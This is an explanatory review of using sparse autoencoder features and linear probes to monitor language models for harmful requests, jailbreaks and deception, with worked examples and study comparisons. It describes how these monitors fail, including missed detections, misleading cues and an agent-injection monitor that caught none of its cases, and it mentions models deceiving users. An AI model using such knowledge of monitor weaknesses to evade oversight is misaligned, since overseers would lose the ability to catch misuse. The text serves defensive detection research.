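# Sparse autoencoder features for detecting and explaining safety-relevant signals inside language models

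## What a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a language model as a short list of active "features" from a set of thousands or millions. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or discussions of neuroscience. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand neural networks by working out what their internal parts do.

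A company that runs a language model wants to notice when someone is using it to plan an attack, or when the model is deceiving its user, but this may not be obvious from the text of the conversation. Safety researchers are interested in sparse autoencoder features because they could help detect these cases from the model's internal activations, and their labels could explain the warning to a human reviewer. The main alternative is the linear probe, a much simpler classifier that doesn't need features.

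### Activations and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that most later interpretability work has adopted. The model first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which then goes through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's vector separately. Each layer computes a result from the current vector and adds that result to it. The running total, which is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a prediction of the next token.

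An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. In the residual stream, it has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating this whole space, and rotating the matrices that interact with it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect any single entry to represent a concept. If the model represents a concept in a simple way, it more likely uses a direction, which is a fixed set of proportions among all the entries. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that models do represent concepts as directions, and both probes and SAEs rely on it.

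### The linear probe

A linear probe looks for one direction that separates two classes. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b > \tau$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $d$ is its length, $b$ is a constant and $\tau$ is the threshold. The weights come from training on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Since a text has many tokens, the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores, and the simplest is to average them.

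Probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model has to compute anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones, which are more elaborate than the linear probe, performed about as well as a prompted language model while using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Google has since put such probes into production.

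Labelling is the bigger burden, because each new model or type of harm requires a new probe, trained on new labelled examples. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) measured the effect of label count by training probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels each. Error fell towards a floor as the labels increased, and the floor was lower for larger models. More labels do not show why a probe raised an alarm. The probe is a list of weights on entries that mean nothing individually, so a reviewer who receives an alarm gets only a score and has to work out what triggered it.

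### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons, the individual units inside a language model's MLP layers, are mostly hard to interpret on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated kinds of input polysemantic.

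The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. Superposition works when few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, at strength 1, then measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the original strengths exactly, so two dimensions have represented three features. But if all three are active at equal strength, the directions cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active.

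Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe two features at right angles, each aligned with one neuron, and then rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition and still got polysemantic neurons. The distinction may not matter much for reading a model, because the remedy in both cases is to look for directions instead of individual neurons.

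### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE searches for those directions without any labels. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into feature strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$, and there are usually many more features than entries in $x$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the constants $b_{\text{enc}}$, called biases, are learned. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

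$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts both parts over many millions of activations to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on using many features, weighted by $\lambda$. Reducing one term tends to increase the other, and the autoencoder generally fails to reconstruct some part of the activation, which can make a detector miss cases.

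A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose the activation is (3, 4). A dictionary with one feature along each axis, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructs it exactly using both features, at strengths 3 and 4. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs it exactly using only that feature, at strength 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. The penalty favours the second dictionary because it uses one active feature instead of two, with a total strength of 5 instead of 7. If activations along that direction are common in the training text, the SAE will tend to learn a feature for them.

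Researchers assume that a direction that substantially lowers the training loss corresponds to something that recurs in text, like a topic or a tone. The loss can't confirm this because it doesn't measure meaning.

SAEs enforce sparsity in three main ways. The L1 version penalises the sum of the feature strengths. The TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models at OpenAI. The JumpReLU version, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), learns a threshold for each feature, sets strengths below it to zero, and penalises the number of active features.

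L1 reduces the number of active features but also shrinks their strengths, a defect that the later versions address. In the example, with the diagonal feature at strength $s$, the loss is $(5-s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is smallest at $s = 5 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the feature's strength is 4.5, and the SAE rebuilds (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4).

A second problem arises if the dictionary holds all three directions. Measuring (3, 4) along them gives 3, 4 and 5, and keeping all three active would reconstruct (6, 8), twice the original activation. TopK with $k = 1$ and JumpReLU with thresholds of 4.5 both keep only the 5. A plain ReLU encoder needs a bias of −4 to set the two axis features to zero, but that bias would also reduce the first axis feature's strength for the activation (6, 0) from the correct 6 to 2.

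On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK for the same number of active features, and that their features were about equally interpretable in human and automated tests. The number of active features allowed may matter more than the mechanism that selects them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, where TopK recovered 98.4% of them at $k = 20$ and 23.4% at $k = 50$. Recovery can't be measured this way in a real language model, because its true features aren't known.

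### From toy models to large ones

The first language-model SAEs to attract wide attention appeared in autumn 2023 and were trained on tiny models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) mainly studied residual streams with 512 and 1,024 dimensions. By an automated score, their features were easier to describe than neurons, but the advantage almost vanished by the final layer. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues split the activations of a one-layer model's 512 neurons into dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features in detail.

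It was unclear whether this would work on a commercial model until May 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Much of the safety interest comes from features the team found for deception, power-seeking, security holes in code and biological weapons. However, much of the largest dictionary was wasted, as about 65% of its features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

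Gao and colleagues got that share down to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. They also replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions were then about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That is a large loss, but we can infer little from it about whether the missing part matters for any particular detection task.

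Researchers can now use published dictionaries instead of training their own. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) does the same for seven Qwen models using TopK SAEs, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. Most of these are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore covers the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which are closer to what people use.

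### How to score a detector

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

When harm is rare, a detector needs an extremely low false-positive rate. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision is below 1%. For even half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, it could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

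Papers often summarise a detector with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which is convenient but is also the problem here. A detector that scores 4% of harmless cases above every harmful case, and the other 96% below every harmful case, has an AUROC of 0.96, which looks excellent. Yet its recall is zero at any false-positive rate under 4%, because the highest scores all belong to harmless cases.

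Something close to this happens in practice. Xueping Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, fixed alarm thresholds in advance and then tested activation-based monitors on new data. One monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of its targets at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget. Another, on a different task, had a lower AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72%. A third had the job of predicting whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, and it caught none of the 38 cases. (That is a small sample, just under the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand, but zero out of 38 is hard to put down to bad luck.)

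Setting the threshold also takes data. Gao's formula requires at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a 5% false-positive rate with 95% confidence, and 299 for a 1% rate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another, and that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful. So a comparison between features and probes is more informative when it gives recall at a stated, low false-positive rate, on data unlike the training set, than when it gives only a difference in AUROC.

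### Better detection and readable reasons

People who build classifiers on SAE features hope to get better detection and a classifier whose decisions people can understand. Detection might improve because a feature for dangerous pathogens, for example, could also work in languages and phrasings that the labelled examples didn't cover. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues pursued both goals with prompts about biological weapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They warned that a classifier on raw activations is a strong baseline and may be the better choice when performance is the priority.

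Detection and explanation need separate tests, because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. To test detection, researchers can train a feature classifier and a linear probe on the same labelled examples and compare their recall on new cases. To test an explanation, they can check whether a feature's label predicts where the feature will be active in unseen text, including text that nearly fits the label but shouldn't count, and whether that feature was responsible for the classifier's score. A label that passes these tests may still describe less than a reviewer assumes. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying, and a feature labelled "deception" could be active in all of those situations.

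## Building a classifier from feature activations

A feature classifier works like a linear probe, but its weights apply to SAE feature strengths instead of the entries of the raw activation. Each weight therefore corresponds to a feature that a person can look up. Building a feature classifier involves more choices than building a probe does. One of them, how to combine tokens, determined whether features beat raw activations in Anthropic's early experiments.

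### Choosing a model, a layer and a dictionary

The classifier usually uses feature activations from the model being monitored, but they can come from a different model. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses features from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to recognise malicious prompts. Such a classifier could screen prompts before they reach any other model.

An SAE only fits the layer it was trained on, so choosing a layer limits which SAEs can be used. Researchers mostly pick a layer near the middle. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared early, middle and late layers of three Gemma 2 models on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text, and the middle layers usually did slightly better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that raw-activation probes worked best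 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, about halfway through the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same layer to detect harmful requests to the chat version of that model. A classifier can also use several layers at once. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) combines the features from four layers of a small Gemma model into one list.

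Dictionaries for the same layer differ in how many features they have and how many are active per token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the total number of features made little difference, but dictionaries with more active features per token gave better classifiers. This can be a problem for anyone who also wants explanations, because in most of the SAEs that Smith and colleagues compared, features became harder to describe as the number of active ones rose.

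The usual quality score, the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reconstructs, can be misleading too. In many models, a few tokens have enormous values along a single direction, which can account for nearly all the variation. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well can score highly even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variation overall but left 33% of the variation outside that direction unexplained. The effect was smaller in the published SAEs they checked. In Gemma Scope 2, excluding the direction roughly doubles the unexplained share. It seems better to compare candidate SAEs on the detection task, using labelled validation data.

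### Pooling feature strengths over tokens

Running a text through the model and the SAE produces a table with one row per token and one column per feature, where almost every entry is zero. The classifier needs a fixed number of inputs however long the text is, so a step called pooling reduces each column to a single number.

Take an invented prompt, "For homework: how does anthrax spread through air?", and suppose that each word and punctuation mark is one token, which makes ten. Three invented features have these strengths, with zeros on the four tokens that the table leaves out:

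| Feature | homework | anthrax | spread | through | air | ? | Maximum | Mean | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Spread through air | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Schoolwork | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Last-token pooling uses the last token because attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so no other token can draw on the entire text. But the model may not have gathered the relevant information there. In the example, the schoolwork feature is inactive by the end. Mean pooling includes every token but dilutes brief signals. A feature with strength 10 on only one token of a 500-token prompt has a mean of 0.02.

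Maximum pooling would keep the activation of 10, but it would also keep a spurious activation of that size, which is more likely to occur in a long text. Each feature's maximum can also come from a different token, so a text that mentions a pathogen in one paragraph and an aerosol hairspray in another may look much like a text that combines the two ideas.

No method of aggregating activations across tokens works best in every case. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scored company-related texts using raw activations and got the best results from the last token on environmental content and from the maximum on social and governance content. Smith and colleagues found that the maximum generally worked best for harmful requests, but only slightly better than using the token that marks the end of the user's turn. They suspect that the model collects information about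 a request's harmfulness at that token.

Gallifant and colleagues tried a cruder method that adds up each feature's strength over all tokens, then replaces the total with 1 if it exceeds 1 and with 0 otherwise. This discards how strong the features were, yet it did about as well as keeping the 50 strongest features of each token. The classifier can also learn how to pool. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention pooling, in which a trained vector gives each token a score, the scores become weights, and the classifier receives the weighted average. That study pools raw activations, but the same method could pool features.

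### Selecting features

Pooling can leave 131,072 numbers per text, which may be far more than the number of labelled examples. A classifier with that many inputs can easily fit chance patterns in its training data, and it has too many weights for a person to read. So researchers often limit it to a few features.

A classifier of this kind, with at most $k$ nonzero weights, is a k-sparse probe. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used k-sparse probes to locate concepts in individual neurons, and later work applied the method to SAE features. Trying every combination is hopeless, since there are more than $10^{68}$ ways to choose 16 features out of 131,072. The usual shortcut is to rank the features by how much their average strength differs between the two classes:

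$$\Delta_i = \left|\,\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right|$$

Here $z_i$ is the pooled strength of feature $i$, and the bar means an average over the training texts in that class. A feature that averages 2.0 on harmful prompts and 0.3 on harmless ones has a difference of 1.7. The $k$ features with the largest differences become the classifier's inputs.

The ranking is fast, but it scores each feature separately. If two features respond to nearly the same thing, it can select both, even though the second is largely redundant. It also favours features with large strengths. A feature with strength 0.5 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one would be a perfect detector, but it would score only 0.5 and rank below the less accurate feature above.

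L1 regression considers all the features together. It fits a classifier to the whole set while penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(y_n, p_n) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The first term measures how badly the predicted probabilities $p_n$ match the labels $y_n$ on $N$ training texts. The second term, a penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features. Because the penalty also shrinks the nonzero weights, Smith and colleagues refit the classifier without it on the remaining features. They tried both selection methods on harmful requests and got similar results, as Gurnee and colleagues had with neurons.

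There is no agreed value for $k$, the number of features the classifier uses. Kantamneni and colleagues use 16 for interpretability and 128 for performance. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, a single feature could not fit even the training set, but about 20 could. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding image concepts in SAEs, more systematically picks the smallest $k$ that reaches 95% of the accuracy of a classifier with every feature, up to a limit of 64. For rare harms, recall at a low false-positive rate would suit this rule better than accuracy.

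Before fitting their classifier, Dugan and colleagues can also discard every feature whose label fails an automated test, so that a reviewer has some reason to trust the remaining inputs.

### Fitting the classifier and setting the threshold

The final classifier is nearly always a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i z_i + b\Big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

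Suppose that training with maximum pooling has produced weights of 0.8 for dangerous pathogens, 1.0 for spread through air and −0.5 for schoolwork, with a constant of −4. The invented prompt then gets

$$0.8 \times 5 + 1.0 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 4 - 4 = 1, \qquad \sigma(1) \approx 0.73$$

With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier raises no alarm. The three products, +4, +3 and −2, show how much each feature contributed. Without "For homework:", and with the other strengths unchanged, the sum would be 3 and the score 0.95, which would raise an alarm. This is a weakness, because people with bad intentions can mention homework too. Bricken and colleagues found that their bioweapon classifiers had learned a similarly misleading cue from academic formatting.

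The weights are meaningful only with the pooling method used to train them. The same weights applied to the last-token strengths would give a sum of −1.4 and a score of 0.20.

Real classifiers have more features, and their sums are harder to follow. *When Benchmarks Lie* lists the largest contributions for one roleplay jailbreak prompt. A feature labelled "Harmful AI responses" had a weight of 17.55 and a strength of 0.77, and it contributed 13.44. That contribution alone would put the score almost at 1. The actual score was 0.896, which is above the threshold of 0.5 but corresponds to a sum of only about 2.2. The other features and the constant must therefore have contributed about −11.3 in total.

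The default threshold is 0.5, but one can instead set it for a chosen false-positive rate by scoring harmless texts not used in training and sorting the scores. With 1,000 such texts, a threshold at the eleventh-highest score flags the ten texts that score above it, or 1%. Dugan and colleagues report their detectors' recall at a false-positive rate of 5% or 1%.

All the earlier choices also require data. Building classifiers from dozens of dictionaries and reporting whichever did best on the test set makes SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this by choosing among methods on validation data and reporting only the chosen method's test result. Feature classifiers are more prone to this problem than linear probes because they have more settings to try.

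### Anthropic's bioweapon-prompt study

Much of this procedure follows a study that Bricken and colleagues published at Anthropic in October 2024. They presented their results as preliminary, and the study is now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers adopted its design and disputed its conclusions.

The team trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. It used middle-layer activations from an 18-layer research model and from Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of one million features for Sonnet. The feature classifiers were logistic regressions with an L1 penalty, and the raw-activation probes had an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test data consisted of several synthetic sets and one human-written set.

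On the synthetic sets, features with maximum pooling did about as well as raw activations or slightly better. On the human-written set, reading only the last token worked better than maximum pooling, and raw activations slightly outperformed features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The team wasn't sure why, but pointed out that maximum pooling gives the classifier around a hundred times as many active features per prompt, which makes it easier to fit quirks of synthetic text.

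Kantamneni and colleagues also object to the comparison because Anthropic's team applied maximum pooling to each entry of the raw activations too. A feature's maximum is informative because zero means the feature is absent and a high value means it is strongly present. An individual entry of the residual stream usually has no such meaning, so its maximum is a poor summary. A probe with a better pooling method would have been a stronger baseline.

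Anthropic's chat models learn from conversations with "Human" and "Assistant" tags. The team found that if a language model's training data had these tags, the SAE's training text and the classifier's prompts must have them too. Adding the missing tags to the classifier's data noticeably improved the feature classifiers. The team also trained dictionaries with extra biology text, which should produce more detailed biology features. The extra text improved results on every test set except the human-written one. That text was synthetic, so part of the gain may come from its resemblance to the synthetic tests.

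I would give the human-written set the most weight, since it is closest to what a deployed classifier would see.

Where features did worse than raw activations, the team trained a separate logistic regression on the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation the dictionary missed. The classifier then took this regression's predicted probability as an extra input alongside the features. In a last-token test on Claude 3 Sonnet, this closed the gap with raw activations. That is roughly what one would expect, because the reconstruction and the error add up to the original activation. However, the part of the score that comes from the error has no label.

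More surprisingly, the error alone did about as well as the features or the raw activations. The team suspected that L1 shrinkage was the cause. In the earlier example, where the SAE rebuilt (3, 4) as (2.7, 3.6), the error of (0.3, 0.4) points in the same direction as the feature, so a linear classifier could read the feature from the error. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether the dictionary lacked the relevant concepts. The effect should also be weaker in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, which shrink strengths less, but the team did not follow this up.

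The study also tested decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to single features. The team used validation data to choose a depth of five tests. The trees did worse than logistic regression, although trees on features did better than trees on raw activations. However, a person can follow a tree's whole decision. A simplified two-level tree used just three features, which represented dangerous pathogens, turning something into an aerosol, and keeping a pathogen viable. Its cut-offs were close to zero, so each test effectively checked whether a feature was active at all.

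### Adapting a dictionary to chat data

Anthropic's findings on tags and biology text suggest that a dictionary should be trained on text like the text it will be used on, but published dictionaries often aren't. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained most of the original Gemma Scope dictionaries on base models, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, applied a dictionary trained on the base model to conversations with the chat versions. Training that dictionary took about 136 billion tokens, so researchers have good reason to avoid training a new one for every chat model.

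A base model's dictionary carries over to the chat version to some extent. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 0.863 in a small Gemma base model and by 0.886 in its chat version. But the test used ordinary web text, so it can't show whether the dictionary has features for things that occur mainly in conversations, such as a user trying to talk the model out of a refusal.

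In March 2025, after disappointing results with feature classifiers for harmful requests, Smith and colleagues tried training SAEs on chat data. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on that model's activations, but the text was pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data alone and, separately, finetuned the existing ones on a smaller amount of it. Both methods improved the classifiers by about the same amount, so the team recommends finetuning, which is easier.

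As variations on finetuning, the team reset some features to random values to make room for chat-specific ones, and added the classifier's own training prompts to the finetuning text. Neither had a clear effect on detection, though resetting features seemed to make the dictionary harder to interpret. The researchers say their measurements may have been too noisy to detect small differences, and they tested only one task. Retraining could still have an advantage that they missed, but probably not a large one for this kind of request.

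Google's newer dictionaries follow the recommendation. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues finetuned the base-model SAEs on the chat models' replies to prompts from two public conversation datasets.

Dugan and colleagues tested finetuning on a different problem, recognising AI-written text. They compared classifiers built on the published Gemma Scope dictionaries with classifiers built on versions finetuned on text from the task. Finetuning looks worth trying, but it doesn't always help. At a 5% false-positive rate, it raised recall from 84.0% to 86.8% on familiar data. On three unfamiliar test sets, recall rose from 81.8% to 89.1% on the first and from 90.4% to 91.2% on the second, but fell from 86.4% to 85.5% on the third.

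### What it costs to run

An SAE's encoder compares the activation with one direction per feature. Take activations with 4,096 entries and a dictionary of 131,072 features. Each feature needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole encoder needs

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 \approx 1.07 \text{ billion operations per token}$$

A linear probe needs about 8,000 operations to process one activation. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features needs 131,072 times as many for the same activation, because computing each feature takes as much work as running one linear probe.

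Comparing the encoder's computation with the language model's is more useful. According to the formula in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token, plus attention operations that increase with the length of the text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 16 billion operations before attention, so the encoder adds about 7%. With 32 layers and 8,000 tokens of preceding text, attention adds roughly another 4 billion operations, and the encoder then adds about 5%. Reading four layers with dictionaries of this size, in the style of Dugan and colleagues, would add up to 27%. A classifier that reads a second model also requires running that model.

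Two of the earlier choices can greatly reduce the classifier's computation. With last-token pooling, the encoder runs only once per text, while mean and maximum pooling require running it on every token. Feature selection can reduce computation even more. In a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, each feature's strength depends only on its own direction, constant and threshold, so a 16-feature classifier can skip the other 131,056. It then needs about 131,000 operations per token, less than a thousandth of a percent of the model's own computation. TopK dictionaries don't allow this shortcut because a feature is active only if it is among the $k$ strongest, and checking that requires computing all of them.

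The full encoder has about 537 million weights, which take up roughly a gigabyte of memory at 16 bits each. A company could compute only the selected features on all traffic and compute the rest for texts that trigger an alarm, when a reviewer may want to see which other features were active.

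## Controlled comparisons with linear probes

A feature classifier takes more work to build than a linear probe, so someone who only wants detection needs evidence that the classifier catches more. Several teams have compared the two directly, and linear probes have usually performed better, though often by small margins. Probes also tended to do better on data unlike the training set, where researchers had expected features to help.

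A linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can learn faint cues that happen to separate the two classes in the training data, such as the punctuation habits of one source. A classifier restricted to a few features for things like violence or danger is less able to use such cues, so it was reasonable to expect it to hold up better when they change.

### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent study

Smith and colleagues tested this prediction in March 2025 on requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The classifiers had to recognise harmful intent, meaning a request for something harmful. A request kept its harmful label even when a jailbreak (wording meant to get around the model's refusals) succeeded.

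The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, using three role-play scripts and a string of characters from an automated attack. It also put some harmful-looking text inside instructions that made it innocuous, such as asking how many words the text contained, or placing it in a numbered list and telling the model to ignore that item.

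The out-of-distribution test drew its prompts from different sources. The harmful requests came from another benchmark, AdvBench, and the other prompts included some that merely sound toxic. Two new jailbreaks replaced the four used in training, and new innocuous instructions asked the model to repeat the text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, it put the weaker ones in the training data. The team used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

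The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. The best single SAE feature did much worse, though finetuning the SAE on chat data brought it close in some cases. Classifiers with about 20 features did almost perfectly on new examples that resembled the training data but distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution data. Finetuning closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also transferred worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE loses some of the relevant information.

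The prediction failed in this test, but the linear probe scored 0.999, so features could at best have tied. The study therefore doesn't show how the two methods compare on a task where linear probes do badly. The linear probe also had some help from the SAE, because the team had used features to find and remove misleading formatting differences in the training data before training either classifier.

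### The decision to deprioritise SAE research

In the same post, the team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research but keeping SAEs as one tool among others. It cited the harmful-intent result, which would not have been enough on its own, and other groups' negative results on probing, on removing knowledge from models and on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). The team thought that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find useful tasks where they beat simpler methods.

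The post gives several reasons why the result may not generalise. Harmful intent might not break down into a few simple concepts, or it might depend too much on the labellers' values, although it would then be surprising that linear probes transfer so well. The dictionary might lack some of the right directions, or have learned them impurely, and a better SAE could fix that. Pooling features over many tokens also helped little on this task, and the measurements were noisy.

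The team also came to doubt the original argument, because a dictionary may represent a misleading cue just as cleanly as a real sign of harm. Limiting the classifier to a few features doesn't help if one of them is the misleading cue.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment didn't really test SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse classifiers that generalise better than linear probes. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that. He thought a fairer test would have people read the features' descriptions and choose which ones the classifier may use. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a sizeable gap suggests the SAE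 didn't learn the right concepts.

Marks's objection matters less for choosing a detector than for judging SAEs as a scientific tool, because the linear probe was better, whatever the reason. His proposal is still relevant, since it would let a reviewer exclude a bad feature, which a linear probe doesn't allow.

The team held the same view in December 2025, when it wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its prediction about sparse classifiers had mostly turned out false. It still recommended SAEs for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but recommended building a dataset of examples for concepts that researchers can already name.

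### A test on 113 datasets

One task can't settle whether features help in general, so Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and ran them on Gemma 2 9B. The tasks include recognising toxic messages, hate speech and fake news, but most have nothing to do with safety, such as identifying which New York borough a place is in or whether a headline appeared on the front page. The results are therefore better evidence about probing in general than about detecting misuse.

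The researchers wanted to know what SAEs would add for someone who already has good classifiers. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score from five that use raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, and recorded that method's test result. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options.

Adding SAE probes to the available methods can make the outcome worse, because the rule selects the method with the highest validation score. Suppose the best raw-activation method scores 0.91 on validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.92. The rule selects the SAE probe, even if the test scores turn out to be 0.90 and 0.88, respectively. With up to 1,024 training examples, the rule selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly.

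Features had a better chance in settings where a linear probe is hard to train, and the team tried four of them:

| Setting | Range tested | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best available method, with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best available method, with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
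| Distribution shift | 8 datasets, 300 altered test examples each | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

The last two settings needed a direct comparison because the selection rule works only if the validation data resemble the test data. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of the first three settings. The rule often selected them when there were very few examples, but this is weak evidence of an advantage because several methods had perfect validation scores in those cases and the team broke ties in favour of SAEs.

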